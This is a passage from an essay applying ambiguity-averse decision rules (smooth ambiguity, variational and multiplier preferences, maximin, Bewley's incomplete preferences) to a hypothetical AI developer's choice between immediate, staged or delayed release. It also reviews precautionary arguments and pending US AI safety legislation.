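| a = 0.05 | −106 | 9.3 | 17.8 | Delay |

The developer switches from Staged to Delay at about a = 0.024. The value of Delay hardly changes with a, because its expected utility is nearly the same at both probabilities. As a rises without limit, the three values approach −120, −4 and 16, and the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.

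The parameter a is easier to judge from a simpler choice. Suppose an option has an expected utility of 100 if one expert is right and 0 if another is, and the developer thinks the two equally likely to be right. A Bayesian would value the option the same as a sure 50. The developer would value it the same as a sure 28 if a is 0.02, and a sure 14 if a is 0.05. So only quite strong ambiguity aversion would make this developer delay.

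Klibanoff and his co-authors assume that people maximise expected utility both when betting at known odds and when betting on which probability is the right one, but may be more risk averse in the second kind of bet. They drop the step of multiplying the two layers of probability together, which a Bayesian takes for granted. They defend this with the example of a manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. The manager's 20% is based on much less information than a 20% chance in a lottery, so it seems reasonable to be more careful with it.

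They also criticise maxmin expected utility for mixing up belief and attitude. A regulator that acts on a wider set of priors than a developer may see more uncertainty in the evidence or may dislike uncertainty more, and the set alone does not show which. If the set contains only beliefs, then everyone who uses the rule has the same extreme attitude to uncertainty. In the smooth model, μ represents beliefs and φ represents the attitude to uncertainty, so one can ask how a decision would change if the developer became more cautious while the evidence stayed the same.

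The drawback is that someone has to supply μ, which consists of just the kind of probabilities the developer claimed not to have. The choice of μ can change the decision a great deal. If the developer gives 20% a weight of only one in ten and 1% the rest, Staged beats Delay by 37 to 19 even with a at 0.05. A Bayesian with the same weights would average them to 2.9% and choose Proceed. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), which compares several of these models, works mainly with α-maxmin because it is easier to analyse, and mentions that the smooth alternative requires specifying second-order probabilities.

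Observers may also be unable to work out μ and φ from what people choose. Someone can settle a bet on an urn's contents by opening the urn, but nobody can observe afterwards what chance of disaster a single AI release carried. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the smooth model new axioms for people who believe that enough data would reveal the true probability, which is a strong assumption about a technology that changes every few months. Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that some variants of Ellsberg's urns undermine the model's separation of belief from attitude. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, finds that the model handles those cases without difficulty.

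### Penalties for implausible probabilities

Under maxmin expected utility, one extreme opinion can determine the choice. Suppose nine of the developer's ten advisers put the chance of danger at 2% and the tenth puts it at 20%. If the developer consults only the nine, Proceed is worth 78 and the rule favours it. If the developer includes the tenth, Proceed is worth −120 and the rule favours Delay over both Proceed and Staged. Adding more advisers who estimate 2% would not change this result. A Bayesian who gave all ten the same weight would use their average of 3.8% and choose Proceed.

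An extreme prior can also push a developer towards release. An eleventh adviser might accept the 20% figure but think that delay adds a 5% chance of a rival releasing something worse, with a further loss of 1,000 points. Delay's lowest expected utility would then fall from 16 to −34, and Staged, at −4, would become the best choice.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, offer a rule that takes account of how plausible each prior is:

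V(f) = min over all p of {E_p[u(f)] + c(p)}.

*Variational preferences* assign each probability p a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most credible probabilities and rises for less credible ones. Machina and Siniscalchi describe an imaginary opponent who picks the probability to make the chooser as badly off as possible, but who incurs the penalty c(p) for that pick. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors inside a given set and infinite for all others, whereas the general form also allows penalties in between.

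Suppose the developer applies no penalty to a probability of 2% and a penalty of c points to 20%, with the penalty rising linearly between them. Delay is best if c is below about 24, Staged if it is between 24 and 183, and Proceed above that. The tenth adviser still has influence, but how much now depends on how seriously the developer takes the claim.

The axiom behind this rule is weaker than Gilboa and Schmeidler's and allows the size of the stakes to affect a choice between ambiguous options. With c fixed at 50, the developer chooses Staged. The same developer would choose Proceed if every payoff were a tenth as large, and Delay if every payoff were ten times as large. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would choose Delay at all three scales. The variational rule may better describe people who tolerate guesswork when the stakes are small but refuse it when they are large.

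The best-known version comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted *robust control*, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even if the engineer's model is somewhat wrong. Their *multiplier preferences* start from one reference probability q and charge for departures from it:

V(f) = min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + λR(p‖q)}.

R is *relative entropy*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With two outcomes it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The parameter λ is the penalty for each unit of distance, so a small λ means the chooser strongly distrusts the model.

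If the developer's reference probability is 10% and λ is 1,000, Proceed is worth about −83, Staged 26 and Delay 18. Staged stays ahead until λ falls to about 500, when Delay overtakes it. At a λ of 1,000, the developer judges Proceed as if the chance of danger were 25%, Staged as if it were 14% and Delay as if it were barely above 10%. The adjustment is larger for options that would lose more in a disaster.

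Solving the minimisation gives V(f) = −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)], which, as Machina and Siniscalchi point out, ranks options just as expected utility would with a more risk-averse utility function. An observer who saw only a developer's choices about AI releases therefore could not tell whether the developer distrusts the 10% or believes it and strongly dislikes risk. The observer could tell if the same developer also bet at known odds. Strzalecki, who published axioms for these preferences in 2011, shows how to measure the parameters from such choices.

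*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, by Hansen and Sargent, distinguishes between not knowing how to weight several models and suspecting that all of them are flawed. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), covers both. Its rule lets the imaginary opponent use any model from a scientifically motivated set without penalty, and penalises every other probability according to its distance from the set. This makes the chooser more cautious than maxmin expected utility does with the same set. If the developer leaves 1% to 20% unpenalised and sets λ at 1,000, Staged falls from −4 to about −16, because even the top of the range might be too low. Penalties therefore make the rule less cautious only when they apply to probabilities that the developer would otherwise have allowed without penalty.

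### Who sets the range

These rules all ask for a judgement about the evidence, and all but maxmin also ask for a setting that expresses an attitude.

| Rule | Judgement about the evidence | Attitude to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Range of p | Always the worst case |
| α-maxmin | Range of p | α |
| Smooth ambiguity | Values of p and their weights | a |
| Multiplier preferences | Reference probability | λ |

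In principle, this lets technical advisers defend a range for the chance that a system is dangerous, while whoever is responsible for the decision chooses α. That choice is a matter of policy, over which technical expertise gives the advisers no special authority. In practice, a parameter can reflect both attitudes to uncertainty and the state of the evidence. A low λ may mean that the developer is cautious by temperament, or that the evidence for the reference probability is thin.

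For the developer, a maxmin choice depends entirely on the highest estimate in the range. A company that wants to release everywhere has a reason to argue that no serious estimate exceeds 4.1%, and a campaigner who wants a delay needs only one credible estimate above 14.3%. Neither has to change anyone's view of the most likely figure. Similarly, whoever lists the admissible models for a software agent that uses the rule largely determines how cautious the agent will be.

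Climate policy offers a more public way to choose the set, because any reader can check which models were used. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the differences among existing models of the climate and the economy to look for policies that hold up across them. The most robust policy ends carbon emissions by 2050 and keeps warming to 2.2°C on average over the futures considered. This approach would be hard to copy for AI at present. Jones's growth models, for example, take the risk of extinction as an input rather than estimating it.

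Ellsberg suggested one way to limit the influence of extreme priors. The decision-maker forms a best estimate, decides how much confidence ρ to place in it, and scores each option as ρ times its expected utility under that estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility under any of the other reasonable priors. With the ten advisers' average of 3.8% as the estimate and 20% as the worst case, the developer chooses Staged for any ρ between about 0.35 and 0.98. This range is wide enough that the developer doesn't need an exact ρ, but someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

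The economists Alain Chateauneuf and José Faro propose giving every prior a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The chooser ignores priors below some threshold and divides an option's expected utility under each of the others by the confidence in that prior, so the option looks less bad under less credible priors. This requires measuring utilities from zero at the worst possible outcome. Suppose the developer has a confidence of 1 in the nine advisers' 2% and of 0.9 in everything from there up to 20%. Measured from the worst outcome of −1000, Proceed is worth 978, Staged 1,063 and Delay 1,020, so Staged is the best option. But if the scale began at −10,000, because someone had thought of a worse disaster that none of the options could cause, Proceed would be best with the same degrees of confidence. This is awkward for decisions about AI, where people disagree about how bad the worst outcome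 could be.

Statistics can sometimes replace these judgements. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent recommend choosing λ according to how easily the available data could distinguish the reference model from the feared alternative. With λ at 200, the developer judges Staged as if the chance of danger were 41%. If ten comparable systems had already been released without a disaster, a 41% chance would have produced that record only about once in 200 tries, which suggests that this λ is too low.

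*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) takes the range directly from a confidence set, which statisticians construct to contain the truth with, say, 95% probability over repeated samples. An analyst recommends the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set and reports that loss as a certificate. Andrews and Chen prove that no other way of producing such certificates does better. They also bound the expected loss of someone who distrusts the analyst's model but uses the certificates. If losses run from 0 to 1, a safe default has a loss of 0.4, and the person follows the recommendation only when its certified loss is 0.4 or lower, then a 95% confidence set keeps their expected loss to at most 0.43.

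The developer would start from past releases. If 20 comparable systems had gone out without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on p would be 13.9%, and a maxmin developer could choose Staged. Bringing the limit below 4.1%, which would justify Proceed, would take 72 such releases. At 99% confidence, Staged would require 30 releases instead of 20, so the decision still depends partly on the developer's attitude, through the choice of confidence level. The releases also have to be comparable, but each new system is supposed to do things that earlier ones could not. People who disagree about the danger will usually also disagree about whether the earlier releases belong in the count.

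## Precaution against the worst case

The rules that penalise unknown probabilities still require someone to set a range of probabilities, and the choice can then depend on one disputed estimate. Maximin needs no range because it compares only each option's worst outcome, so it selects Delay even if the chance of danger is one in a million. Several philosophers and lawyers have used the rule, with conditions, to argue for strict limits on technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

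### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The conditions come from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule in general. He thought it made sense when three things were true:

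- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a principle for public policy on these conditions. He imagines a choice between option A, which leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B, which leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and this seems right if we know nothing about the probabilities. If A were almost certain to pay $100 and B almost certain to end in the slap, A might be the better choice.

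Gardiner's principle says that governments should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Without the last requirement, anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster. Gardiner thought that climate change qualified because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He thought that genetically modified crops qualified too. Jon Elster, who objected to acting on invented probabilities, defended maximin for nuclear power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is sympathetic to Gardiner's approach, says that the examples of crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. Opinions about whether a technology meets the conditions can evidently change.

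### Tokson's case for regulating AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson applied maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024). He was replying to the computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that policymakers should disregard estimates of extinction risk because nobody can derive them reliably, and that the state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

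Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without knowing exact probabilities. He argues that when a new technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor vetoed it about two weeks later.

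Tokson is right that an unknown probability is no reason for inaction, but this doesn't depend on maximin, since a Bayesian would also refuse to treat an unknown probability as zero. Maximin gives surprisingly little support to a law like SB 1047. Safety requirements make a catastrophe less likely but don't rule it out, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the law.

A safety test that lowered the top of the developer's probability range from 20% to 10% would leave Proceed's worst outcome at −1000, so someone using plain maximin would see no benefit in it. The test would raise Proceed's lowest expected utility from −120 to −10, which matters under maxmin expected utility, but applying that rule requires the range. Taken literally, maximin supports only measures that make the worst possible outcome less bad, such as a ban that works everywhere.

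Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms. This is sensible, but policymakers who make that comparison are no longer relying on maximin.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Rawls's third condition is the easiest to meet, since almost everyone would find human extinction unacceptable. The first is more doubtful, because someone who can defend a probability range of 1% to 20% knows more than it allows. Tokson himself defends experts' estimates of AI risk as reasonable inferences from relevant precedents, and the more convincing his defence is, the weaker the case for a rule that ignores probabilities.

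Most of the disagreement concerns the second condition, that the decision-maker cares little for the gains. The developer who chooses Delay is guaranteed at least 0 but gives up a possible 100. Whether 100 is a lot depends on what AI would provide. In Jones's model, a fairly risk-averse society should accept only a small risk of extinction for higher consumption alone, but a much larger risk if AI also lengthens lives.

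The condition is therefore fairly plausible for an AI that only makes rich countries richer, and implausible for one that cures cancer. It is also less plausible for people who are now poor, because higher consumption could mean much more to them. A six-month pause postpones most of the gains, while a permanent ban gives them up, so someone could accept Rawls's argument for the pause and reject it for the ban.

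### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, examines four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, from weakest to strongest.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If a dollar would remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, everyone should obviously pay it. Sunstein agrees that the second condition nearly confines the rule to such easy cases. In real disputes, such as those over AI, eliminating the worst case would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. He concludes that the interesting question is whether maximin can be reasonable when it means giving up such gains, which requires relaxing the second condition.

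Economists such as Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected in the 1970s that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option gives a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible. Another gives a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Under maximin, one must choose the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases in which the probabilities are unknown, and they are given in this example.

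He concedes that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty. If the developer knew that p was between 0.02% and 0.05%, Proceed would be worth more than 99 and Delay about 20, but maximin would still select Delay. A defender of maximin therefore has to explain why a chooser should consider only the worst outcome when the range is 0 to 100%, but not when it is narrow. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem because its recommendation depends on the range.

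The third objection is Friedman's claim that people's choices always reveal probabilities, so uncertainty in Knight's sense does not exist. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty. This is a good reply to anyone who treats inferred probabilities as evidence about the world, but it is less effective against Savage's followers, who never claimed that a person's probabilities had to match objective ones and would still tell the developer to act on a best estimate.

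The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. He largely accepts this, but adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them now. His concession still means that plain maximin applies in few cases. If the evidence about AI supports any useful range, using maximin would mean ignoring that information.

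### What caution costs

Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. For example, one option might lead to 10 or −5, and another to 15 or −6. A chooser following maximin would take the first, but this is reasonable only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, as it would if lives depended on it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or at worst lose $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss would make little sense.

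When two options have similar worst outcomes, Sunstein would choose the one with a far better best outcome. He considers maximin most attractive when the worst cases differ greatly, the possible gains do not, and following the rule does not itself cause extremely large losses. He describes this approach as a crude cost–benefit analysis without probabilities. It requires the chooser to judge roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just rank them.

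In the developer's problem, moving from Proceed to Staged improves the worst outcome by 700 and lowers the best by 30, a ratio of about 23 to 1, which looks like an excellent trade. Moving from Staged to Delay improves the worst outcome by 300 and lowers the best by 50, a less clear trade at 6 to 1.

These ratios are equivalent to the switching points, since 30/730 is 4.1% and 50/350 is 14.3%. Someone who maximises expected utility and considers 6 to 1 a good enough trade is treating the chance of danger as higher than 14.3%. Sunstein's method lets a regulator avoid stating a probability, but a Bayesian could fairly say that judging whether the trade is good enough amounts to judging the probability.

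Maximin is also a problem when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and as many hazards that are bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. A society that follows maximin may spend everything on a single possible catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that will almost certainly happen.

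Plain maximin does not justify spending on a precaution that leaves an equally bad catastrophe possible. If a society can afford to eliminate only one of ten equally bad possible catastrophes, the worst outcome is the same whichever one it eliminates, and the same if it does nothing. Maximin therefore ranks all these options equally. To choose between them, the society needs probabilities, or at least some view of which threats are more credible.

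Even a single threat can use up the budget. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, points out that if a harm is bad enough, more research into it always seems worthwhile, so it is hard to justify stopping. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to live religiously. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the evidence for AI and similar threats is much better than the evidence for particular religious doctrines. Munthe answers that any minimum standard of evidence must itself be justified. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic needs a justification for the same reason.

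Munthe's solution is to limit what he calls the *price of precaution*, which includes direct costs, delayed benefits and any new risks that the precautions create. One way is to look for an option that is good enough and require a much stronger justification for anything riskier. But he finds it slightly more promising to limit how people apply the theory in practice than to build a limit into the theory. In Jones's model, safety spending has a stopping point because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, but he can calculate that point only by assuming a probability of extinction.

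### When delay can also end in disaster

Rawls's argument supports Delay only if Delay has a safe minimum, because there is no point in giving up gains for a guarantee that does not exist. Sunstein criticised strong forms of precaution on similar grounds in *Laws of Fear* (2005). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that he called the precautionary principle potentially "paralyzing" because it could forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between.

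Suppose that delaying, and only delaying, leaves room for a less careful developer to go first. With probability q, this leads to a disaster worth −1000 in place of Delay's usual payoff. The developer knows only that q is somewhere between 0 and 15%. Delay's expected utility is now

(1 − q)(20 − 20p) − 1000q.

With p at 20% and q at 15%, this comes to about −136.

| Option | Worst outcome | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
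|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1000 | −120 | 89 |
| Staged | −300 | −4 | 66.3 |
| Delay | −1000 | −136 | 19.8 |

Staged is now the best option under both maximin and maxmin expected utility, replacing Delay. If a staged release were impossible, a developer using maxmin expected utility would release the system everywhere at once as a precaution. Staged is also better than Delay under α-maxmin, whatever the weight on the worst case, because its lowest and highest expected utilities are both higher.

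The result changes even if the highest admissible value of q is below 15%. Under maxmin expected utility, Staged overtakes Delay once that value passes about 2%, and Proceed overtakes Delay at about 13.4%. A company that wants to release its system therefore needs only one credible story about a reckless rival to justify release under this rule.

The value of q depends on who delays. A company that stops alone leaves every competitor free to continue. In October 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a collective action problem in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind (*Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, MeriTalk, 2026). A federal law would bind American competitors but not foreign ones.

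In a post quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues against a pause because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and the benefits are too great to give up. He still wants to slow down. These positions are consistent if q is much lower for a slowdown than for a full stop. Someone who thinks an enforceable international agreement is possible could accept the same reasoning and support a pause.

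Forgone benefits are harder to fit into a worst-case rule. Under maximin, they matter only if their absence leaves someone in a terrible situation. A comfortable society's loss of a decade of growth would not count, but a pandemic that AI could have stopped might. The worst outcome of delay would then be facing that pandemic without the AI.

### The state of the world or one's own effect

An ambiguity-averse person also has to decide whether they want less uncertainty about how things turn out overall or about how much difference their own action makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *On the desire to make a difference*, defining a person's difference as how much better the outcome is than if that person had done nothing.

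Suppose the developer can fund a research programme that halves the chance of danger, whatever it is, so that the range falls from 1–20% to 0.5–10%. The expected utility of a staged release then ranges from 33 to about 68, instead of from −4 to 66.3. The programme makes the developer's prospects better and less ambiguous, but its own contribution is highly ambiguous, because it is worth about 2 points if the original chance was 1% and 37 if it was 20%.

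A second programme would add exactly 5 points in every case. Someone who wants to maximise the lowest overall expected utility chooses the research, because that figure is 33 with the research and 1 with the second programme. Someone who wants to maximise the smallest difference they might make chooses the second programme, because its smallest difference is 5 points and the research's is 2. Both people are averse to ambiguity and have the same evidence.

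Greaves and her co-authors argue that the second attitude is not purely benevolent. In one of their examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two people each choose an urn to bet on. One wins if the ball drawn is black, and the other wins if it is red. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second does as much good as saving 10.5. Each person may choose the first urn because they want a known chance of saving lives. Exactly one of them will then win, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the second urn, exactly one would still have won, and the result would certainly have been better.

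Under α-maxmin, if both people think the chance of either colour in the second urn is between 40% and 60%, they choose the first urn whenever they give the worst case a weight above about 0.62. The loss arises because each is averse to ambiguity about their own contribution. If they were averse only to ambiguity about the total, each would have a reason to choose the second urn when the other did.

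Greaves and colleagues do not say that wanting to make a reliable difference is always wrong, since a donor might reasonably want a more meaningful life. They also acknowledge that aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect avoids one fault of aversion to risk about that effect, which can lead people to prefer options that are plainly worse for the total good. *Better difference-making views*, an essay by a writer with some sympathy for this kind of risk aversion, objects that it gives special status to a default option and may favour doing nothing, since almost any action could backfire. The essay extends some of its objections to ambiguity aversion. They seem especially strong for governments, because citizens presumably care how safe they are, not how much of that safety a particular ministry provides.

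But caring about the world rather than one's own contribution does not always favour work to reduce existential risks. A simple α-maxmin model, based on earlier work by Andreas Mogensen, one of Greaves's co-authors, compares such work with a charity that reliably does a small amount of good. The numbers represent the total value of the future. In the first case, the work would certainly succeed but may be unnecessary, and in the second, it is certainly necessary but may fail.

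| Option | Case 1: work is decisive | Case 1: work is unnecessary | Case 2: work is decisive | Case 2: work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Work on existential risk | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the first case, where the doubt is about whether anyone needs the work, an ambiguity-averse person chooses the work because it guarantees 100. In the second, where the doubt is about whether the work will succeed, the same person chooses the charity because it guarantees 1. Suppose the chance that the work is decisive lies between 0.1% and 5%, and let α be the weight a person puts on the worst expected value. The work is then better in the first case if α is above about 0.18, and in the second if α is below about 0.82. Someone with an α of 0.9 would therefore fund the work in the first case and refuse in the second.

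The second case is probably closer to most real projects, because nobody can be sure that a given piece of safety research will be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The developer's research programme still makes the future less ambiguous, because it reliably removes half the danger, even though a disaster remains possible. Ambiguity aversion about the world therefore favours safety measures with dependable effects, such as a tested shutdown procedure, more than speculative research that may achieve nothing.

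### Who has to prove what

Courts and regulators decide who bears the burden of proof and seldom choose between decision rules. Whoever bears the burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the burden should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Criminal courts demand strong proof from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is worse.

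The principle has a simple form. If restricting a safe system costs a, and allowing a dangerous one costs b, then restricting is better on average when the chance of danger exceeds

a / (a + b).

For the original choice between Staged and Delay, a is 50 and b is 300, which again gives 14.3%. If a dangerous system did ten times as much harm in a staged release, the figure would be 1.6%. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might end the species. His argument doesn't need maximin, but it sets a low threshold for taking a risk seriously, not for banning something. The value of a can also be very large if restriction carries dangers of its own.

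Druzin and two colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the *precautionary principle*, best known from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration concerns the environment, but treaties on chemicals and food safety contain similar principles. In 2011, an international maritime tribunal linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence when there are plausible indications of risk. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats that private companies create.

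The precautionary principle is more convincing as a permission to limit AI than as a duty to do so. Trade and European courts have let governments restrict products while the science was unsettled, so a state could probably defend limits on AI in the same way. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Even if the duty exists, "cost-effective" means reaching a given level of safety as cheaply as possible, and the principle does not set that level, so a state could accept the duty and still not know whether to require a staged release or a delay.

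Druzin and his co-authors also want developers to bear the burden of proof, partly because developers know most about their own systems. They admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might be relevant but rejected the argument that it reversed the burden of proof.

The United States has no federal law on the question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, describes three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government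 evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher threshold for government action. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (Reuters, 2026), the government could block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model. In November, the law firm Baker Botts described the text in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) as an early, private draft.

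Suppose the evidence about the developer's system supports any chance of danger from 1% to 20%, and further tests cannot narrow the range. Under the MONITOR Act, the system stays unreleased until the regulator approves it. If approval required proof that the chance was below 4.1%, the developer could not provide it. Under Anthropic's draft, the release goes ahead unless the government can prove an imminent catastrophe, and a range that starts at 1% is unlikely to persuade a judge. The word "imminent" also excludes even large dangers if they build up slowly. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would give companies a reason to be careful about ordinary accidents, but because nobody could sue after human extinction, it would be less effective at deterring companies from risking it.

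Amodei's public proposals have since become stricter. The outline he published on 30 November would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models, and Common Dreams reports that it would let the government block models judged unsafe. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The companies currently operate under a voluntary accord that their chief executives signed with President Trump in September, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according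 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a veto would take about 30 Republican votes there and 11 in the Senate.

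## Leaving some options unranked

With any of the rules discussed so far, the developer can work out what to choose once someone has supplied a range, a weight or a penalty. Some theorists doubt that the evidence always supports an answer. On their view, a person who doesn't know a probability need not be pessimistic about it, and may have no preference between two options without thinking them equally good.

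### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley circulated a theory of this kind in 1986. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, keeps the other main axioms of expected utility but drops the requirement that a person can rank any two options. He shows that such a person has a set of priors C and prefers option f to option g exactly when

E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

The priors have to be unanimous. In the developer's problem, they never are:

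| Comparison | Difference in expected utility | At p = 1% | At p = 20% | Changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed minus Staged | 30 − 730p | 22.7 | −116 | 4.1% |
| Staged minus Delay | 50 − 350p | 46.5 | −20 | 14.3% |
| Proceed minus Delay | 80 − 1080p | 69.2 | −136 | 7.4% |

Every difference changes sign between 1% and 20%, so the developer cannot rank any of the three pairs. This differs from indifference, because if Staged and Delay were equally good, adding one point to Delay would make it better. But with that point added, Staged would still be ahead by 45.5 points at 1%, so the pair would remain unranked.

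Bewley's second assumption is *inertia*, which means that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Without inertia, a developer who plans to delay might switch to a staged release, since neither is better under every prior. The developer might then switch back to a delay that scores one point lower than the original plan whatever happens, because the staged release and this worse delay are also unranked. Under inertia, the developer never makes the first switch. Bewley argues that inertia is compatible with rationality, but says that rationality does not require it.

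His theory is appealing partly because it explains why people who disagree so rarely bet. If two Bayesians put the chance of danger at 5% and 12%, both should welcome a bet at odds that imply 8%. Two people who follow Bewley's rule will bet with each other only if their ranges don't overlap. If one adviser's range is 1% to 10% and another's is 5% to 20%, there are no odds at which both would want to bet.

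Bewley's theory also makes different predictions about insurance than maxmin expected utility does. The emergency defences described earlier have an expected benefit of between 0.65 and 13 points, before subtracting their cost. A maxmin developer who has chosen a staged release would give up as many as 13 points to add them. Under Bewley's rule, the developer would give up at most 0.65 points to add them, but if they were already part of the plan, would drop them only in return for more than 13. Bewley thought that gaps like this might explain why markets for some kinds of insurance don't exist. His theory doesn't predict the choices that most people make with Ellsberg's urn, because neither bet in each pair is better under every prior.

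### Imprecise probabilities and two choice rules

Philosophers reached a similar position by asking what people should believe. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce argued that when evidence is thin or unspecific, a reasonable person's degree of belief is represented by a set of probability functions rather than a single number. Philosophers call these sets *imprecise probabilities*.

Adam Elga, a critic of the idea, gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should be 54% confident, rather than 18% or 91%, that the next object will be toothpaste. A faster computer would not help, because the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. A set of functions also avoids the earlier difficulty with the principle of insufficient reason, because it can include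 the functions of both the adviser who spreads probability over percentages and the one who spreads it over "one in *N*".

A precise belief is sometimes justified even when the chance is unknown. Joyce imagines a coin of unknown bias, drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The chance of heads could be almost anything, but the symmetry justifies a belief of exactly one half. Evidence about AI seldom has this kind of symmetry.

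Two rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities are standard:

- *Maximality*, associated with Walley, permits an option unless some single alternative is better under every admissible prior.
- *E-admissibility*, associated with Levi, permits an option only if it is best, or equal best, under at least one admissible prior.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that both rules reduce to maximising expected utility when there is a single prior. They also agree whenever there are only two options. To see them differ, suppose that a careful staged release is impossible and the developer can only manage a Patchy release, which has weak checks and is worth 40 if the system is safe and −400 if it is dangerous.

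| Option | At p = 1% | At p = 6% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
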